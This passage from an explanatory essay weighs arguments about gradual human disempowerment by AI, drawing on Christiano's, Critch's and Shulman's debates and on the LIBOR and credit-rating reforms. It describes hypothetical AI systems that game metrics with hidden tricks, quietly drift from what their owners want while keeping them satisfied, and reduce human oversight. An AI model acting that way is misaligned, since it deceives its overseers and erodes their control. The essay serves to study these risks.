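A healthy government might correct a failing economy, and a healthy culture might correct a failing government, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between these systems can spread harm just as easily. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its wealth for decades to influence both laws and attitudes.

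Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken people's influence over another. If AI took most jobs and the government supported everyone from taxes on AI companies, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on their work. If the government regulated AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it would gain power over what they think. Giving citizens more power over the government would leave it more exposed to whatever AI had done to the culture. AI's usefulness would push the economy, the government and the culture in the same direction, so people couldn't rely on any one of them to correct the others.

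This resembles the problem of shared error. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no central authority and that its resilience has historically come from having many parts that fail in different ways. The argument is plausible if AI replaces most human labour, but much weaker if people remain necessary in even one of the three systems, because they could use that position to bargain over the others.

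### Four ways to resist without a plan

"Resistance" covers several mechanisms, and they respond to reform differently.

Lobbying comes closest to what a strong optimizer would do. Suppose a flawed measure earns ten companies $100 million a year each and costs 100 million people $20 each. Society loses a net $1 billion a year, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an evening fighting over $20. The companies don't need to coordinate, and they will spend more as the threat to the measure grows.

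When people depend on a system, reforming it hurts even those who want the change. In Critch's story, people can't stop the companies because they rely on them for basic needs. A system can survive without anyone defending it if switching it off would cut the food supply. Dependence can also create political support, since people whose jobs rely on a system have a reason to vote for it.

The cost of moving first can block a reform that everybody wants. Suppose 100 firms use a flawed measure, and a better one would be worth $8 million a year to each. A firm that switches also loses $20 million times the share of other firms still on the old measure, because its figures no longer match theirs. A firm that switches alone therefore loses $12 million, and switching pays only if more than 60 percent of the others have done so. If a campaign gets 55 firms to switch, they will drift back, but if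 it gets 65 to switch, it can stop, because the rest will follow. Unlike a strong optimizer's resistance, this resistance doesn't grow in response to a bigger push, and past the threshold the same incentives favour the reform.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives railway gauge, the distance between the rails, as an example of a choice that becomes hard to reverse. Governments and wars could still change the gauge. A law settled Britain's "gauge war" in 1846, and after the American Civil War a single gauge replaced more than twenty incompatible ones.

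AI companies face a similar problem over how much work to hand to AI. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September that the industry was split over calls for a coordinated slowdown. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (quoted in Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned against losing control. It also reports that Amodei thinks AI's ability to improve itself may need limits, and that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September. These leaders may be sincere, but Christiano's and Critch's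 arguments don't require anyone to want a loss of control, so the leaders' agreement does little to answer them. A binding agreement among their companies would be much better evidence against those arguments.

As institutions lose expertise, they lose the people who could design a repair. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild lost expertise by normal means. Suppose an agency has 100 experts, loses 8 percent of them each year and trains no replacements. After ten years it has 43, who can still teach newcomers, but after 40 years it has three or four. The paper also warns that formal channels for objections can make things worse. People who see an agency record and review their complaints may accept further automation without noticing that the reviewers are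 AI systems and that almost no complaint succeeds. The paper sets this in an imagined 2049 and leaves open where the threshold lies.

### Using AI to undo the damage

In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the slow middle stage of the scenario is unstable and would give way to one extreme or the other. In his view, if people had fairly well-aligned AI, meaning AI that does roughly what they want, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as manipulation by social media feeds that maximize clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

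Christiano agreed that the middle stage might be brief. He had focused on it because it is the last period in which people could act, and he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Another commenter doubted that half-aligned AI could do the repairs, since it might aim at the wrong thing there too. The plan would work if people could check the AI's solutions, but then supervising it would have been fairly easy from the start.

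Shulman's reply also depends on whoever has the AI wanting the repair. The owner of a profitable feed may have AI that could fix it but no reason to use it that way. Users could filter the feed with their own AI, but only if the owner couldn't block it. So better AI helps more directly with the loss of understanding than with lobbying.

Other critics doubted that AI changes much. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organizations already chase what is easy to measure and that people usually limit the damage. He also argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano conceded that AI's difficulty with such goals comes from current methods and is not inherent. Rohin Shah expected AI to improve human reasoning, so people might get better at fixing the problem as it grows.

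People have often noticed when a new way of optimizing went wrong. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used his method for solving optimization problems to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, it proposed 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually chose a diet by common sense. Dantzig could read each answer before he ate anything, but software that already sets prices or approves claims acts before anyone reads its plan.

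Donald Hobson, another commenter, thought that even then the mistakes would be visible. A program rewarded for lower crime figures might make the reporting forms longer, but people would soon notice and forbid it. It would have to fail publicly many times before it found a trick that nobody saw. This suggests that hidden tricks would emerge slowly, but each ban removes a visible trick and leaves the hidden ones, much as the inspector leaves the subtle firms.

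*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people could not respond to such problems as they emerge. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent and AI might increase their effective control. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of Kulveit's co-authors accepted that the outcome is uncertain and said the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. Countries in an arms race might use AI diplomats to reach a treaty, or the diplomats might race to make threats they could not take back.

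### Would aligned companies build a production web?

Christiano himself doubted Critch's story, and the two argued about it at length in 2021. Christiano asked why a company would maximize production if its AI served its shareholders. He argued that an AI chief executive serving shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still spend the proceeds on what they wanted, and that it would tell the board if the company were heading for disaster.

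Critch replied that the board would have told the AI to stop checking in. Meetings slow a company down, so each board gives up a little control to keep pace with the others, though it wishes they would all stop doing so. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is simply misaligned. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, since small imperfections can compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

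They disagreed more deeply about how much people would lose by keeping human values. Christiano compared someone who saves 95 percent of their income with an economy that saves 99 percent. He estimated that the person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share falls by closer to a third, which makes his point stronger. People could spend a good deal on their own welfare and still keep much of their influence.

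Critch thought the pressure would be greater, because groups that care only about power would find it easier to cooperate. Christiano doubted this, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose out to one that sold them. Critch did not reply with a worked example of such cooperation, so this remains the weakest part of his argument. His argument is stronger for cases where control is lost because every board fears being slow, since these require no cooperation.

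Shulman argued that a few governments could force a slowdown, because the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. He thought that if AI advisers honestly told these countries' leaders that they were about to die, the leaders would act as they do to avoid nuclear war, not as they do over climate change. Critch still put the chance that such a race ends in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single agent. Shulman's argument is strong for sudden extinction but weaker for harms that never look like an emergency.

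### Conflict as a brake

Jedlička objects that nearly all the feedback loops in gradual scenarios reinforce the harm, while he thinks real societies also push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Europe, China and the United States also have different institutions, so he doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. Even the expectation of powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

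This is a fair criticism of any account that treats people as passive. But resistance also has to be strong enough to stop the process. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help governments predict and prevent protest. History is therefore better evidence that conflict would occur than that people would win it.

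### A benchmark that ended and a fee system that survived

Reforms of existing measures are a modest test of these arguments, since they involve the same four obstacles at a slower pace.

LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was a proxy for what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates, and loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars used the average. In 2012 regulators fined Barclays for submitting false figures, and they later fined other banks. Britain tightened its supervision of the rate, but the market kept using it because lenders and traders want the benchmark that everybody else uses.

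In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that the panel banks had made only fifteen suitable transactions in 2016 for one currency and loan period. He said his agency would stop pressing banks to submit LIBOR estimates after 2021. Most versions of LIBOR ended then, and the main dollar versions ended in June 2023. By then an American group of banks and officials had chosen a replacement based on actual overnight loans, and Congress had passed a law to convert old contracts that had no workable alternative.

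Institutions depended heavily on LIBOR, and moving first put them at a serious disadvantage. This helped keep the discredited measure in use for about a decade but did not stop the reform. A fixed end date removed the advantage of waiting, just as a campaign succeeds once enough firms have switched. Lobbying was weaker than it might have been because submitting estimates had become a legal risk for the banks and earned them little. The reform also succeeded because people still understood the contracts well enough to rewrite them.

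By contrast, reformers failed after the crisis to stop issuers from choosing their own credit rating agencies. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board choose the agency for each new structured security. The agencies opposed it, and the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study instead. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 and the SEC held a public discussion in 2013, but issuers continued to choose their raters.

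Some opponents had reasons other than self-interest. They feared that investors would treat assigned ratings as government-approved, and that agencies with guaranteed business would have less reason to be accurate. But the agencies had much more to lose than LIBOR's panel banks did, while the investors who would have gained were scattered and faced no deadline. The same act made progress where regulators could act alone, by telling them to remove ratings from their own rules, but it could not remove ratings from private investment mandates.

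Two cases cannot establish a rule, and their outcomes were known when they were chosen. But they fit the view that an unplanned crowd delays correction mainly because its members depend on the measure and moving first puts them at a disadvantage, and that it stops correction when a few members profit from the measure. The LIBOR reform also relied on officials who understood the system and had authority over the banks that produced the rate. In Christiano's scenario, officials no longer understand the system, and in the third version of Critch's story, they lose their authority because companies can move to countries with looser rules.
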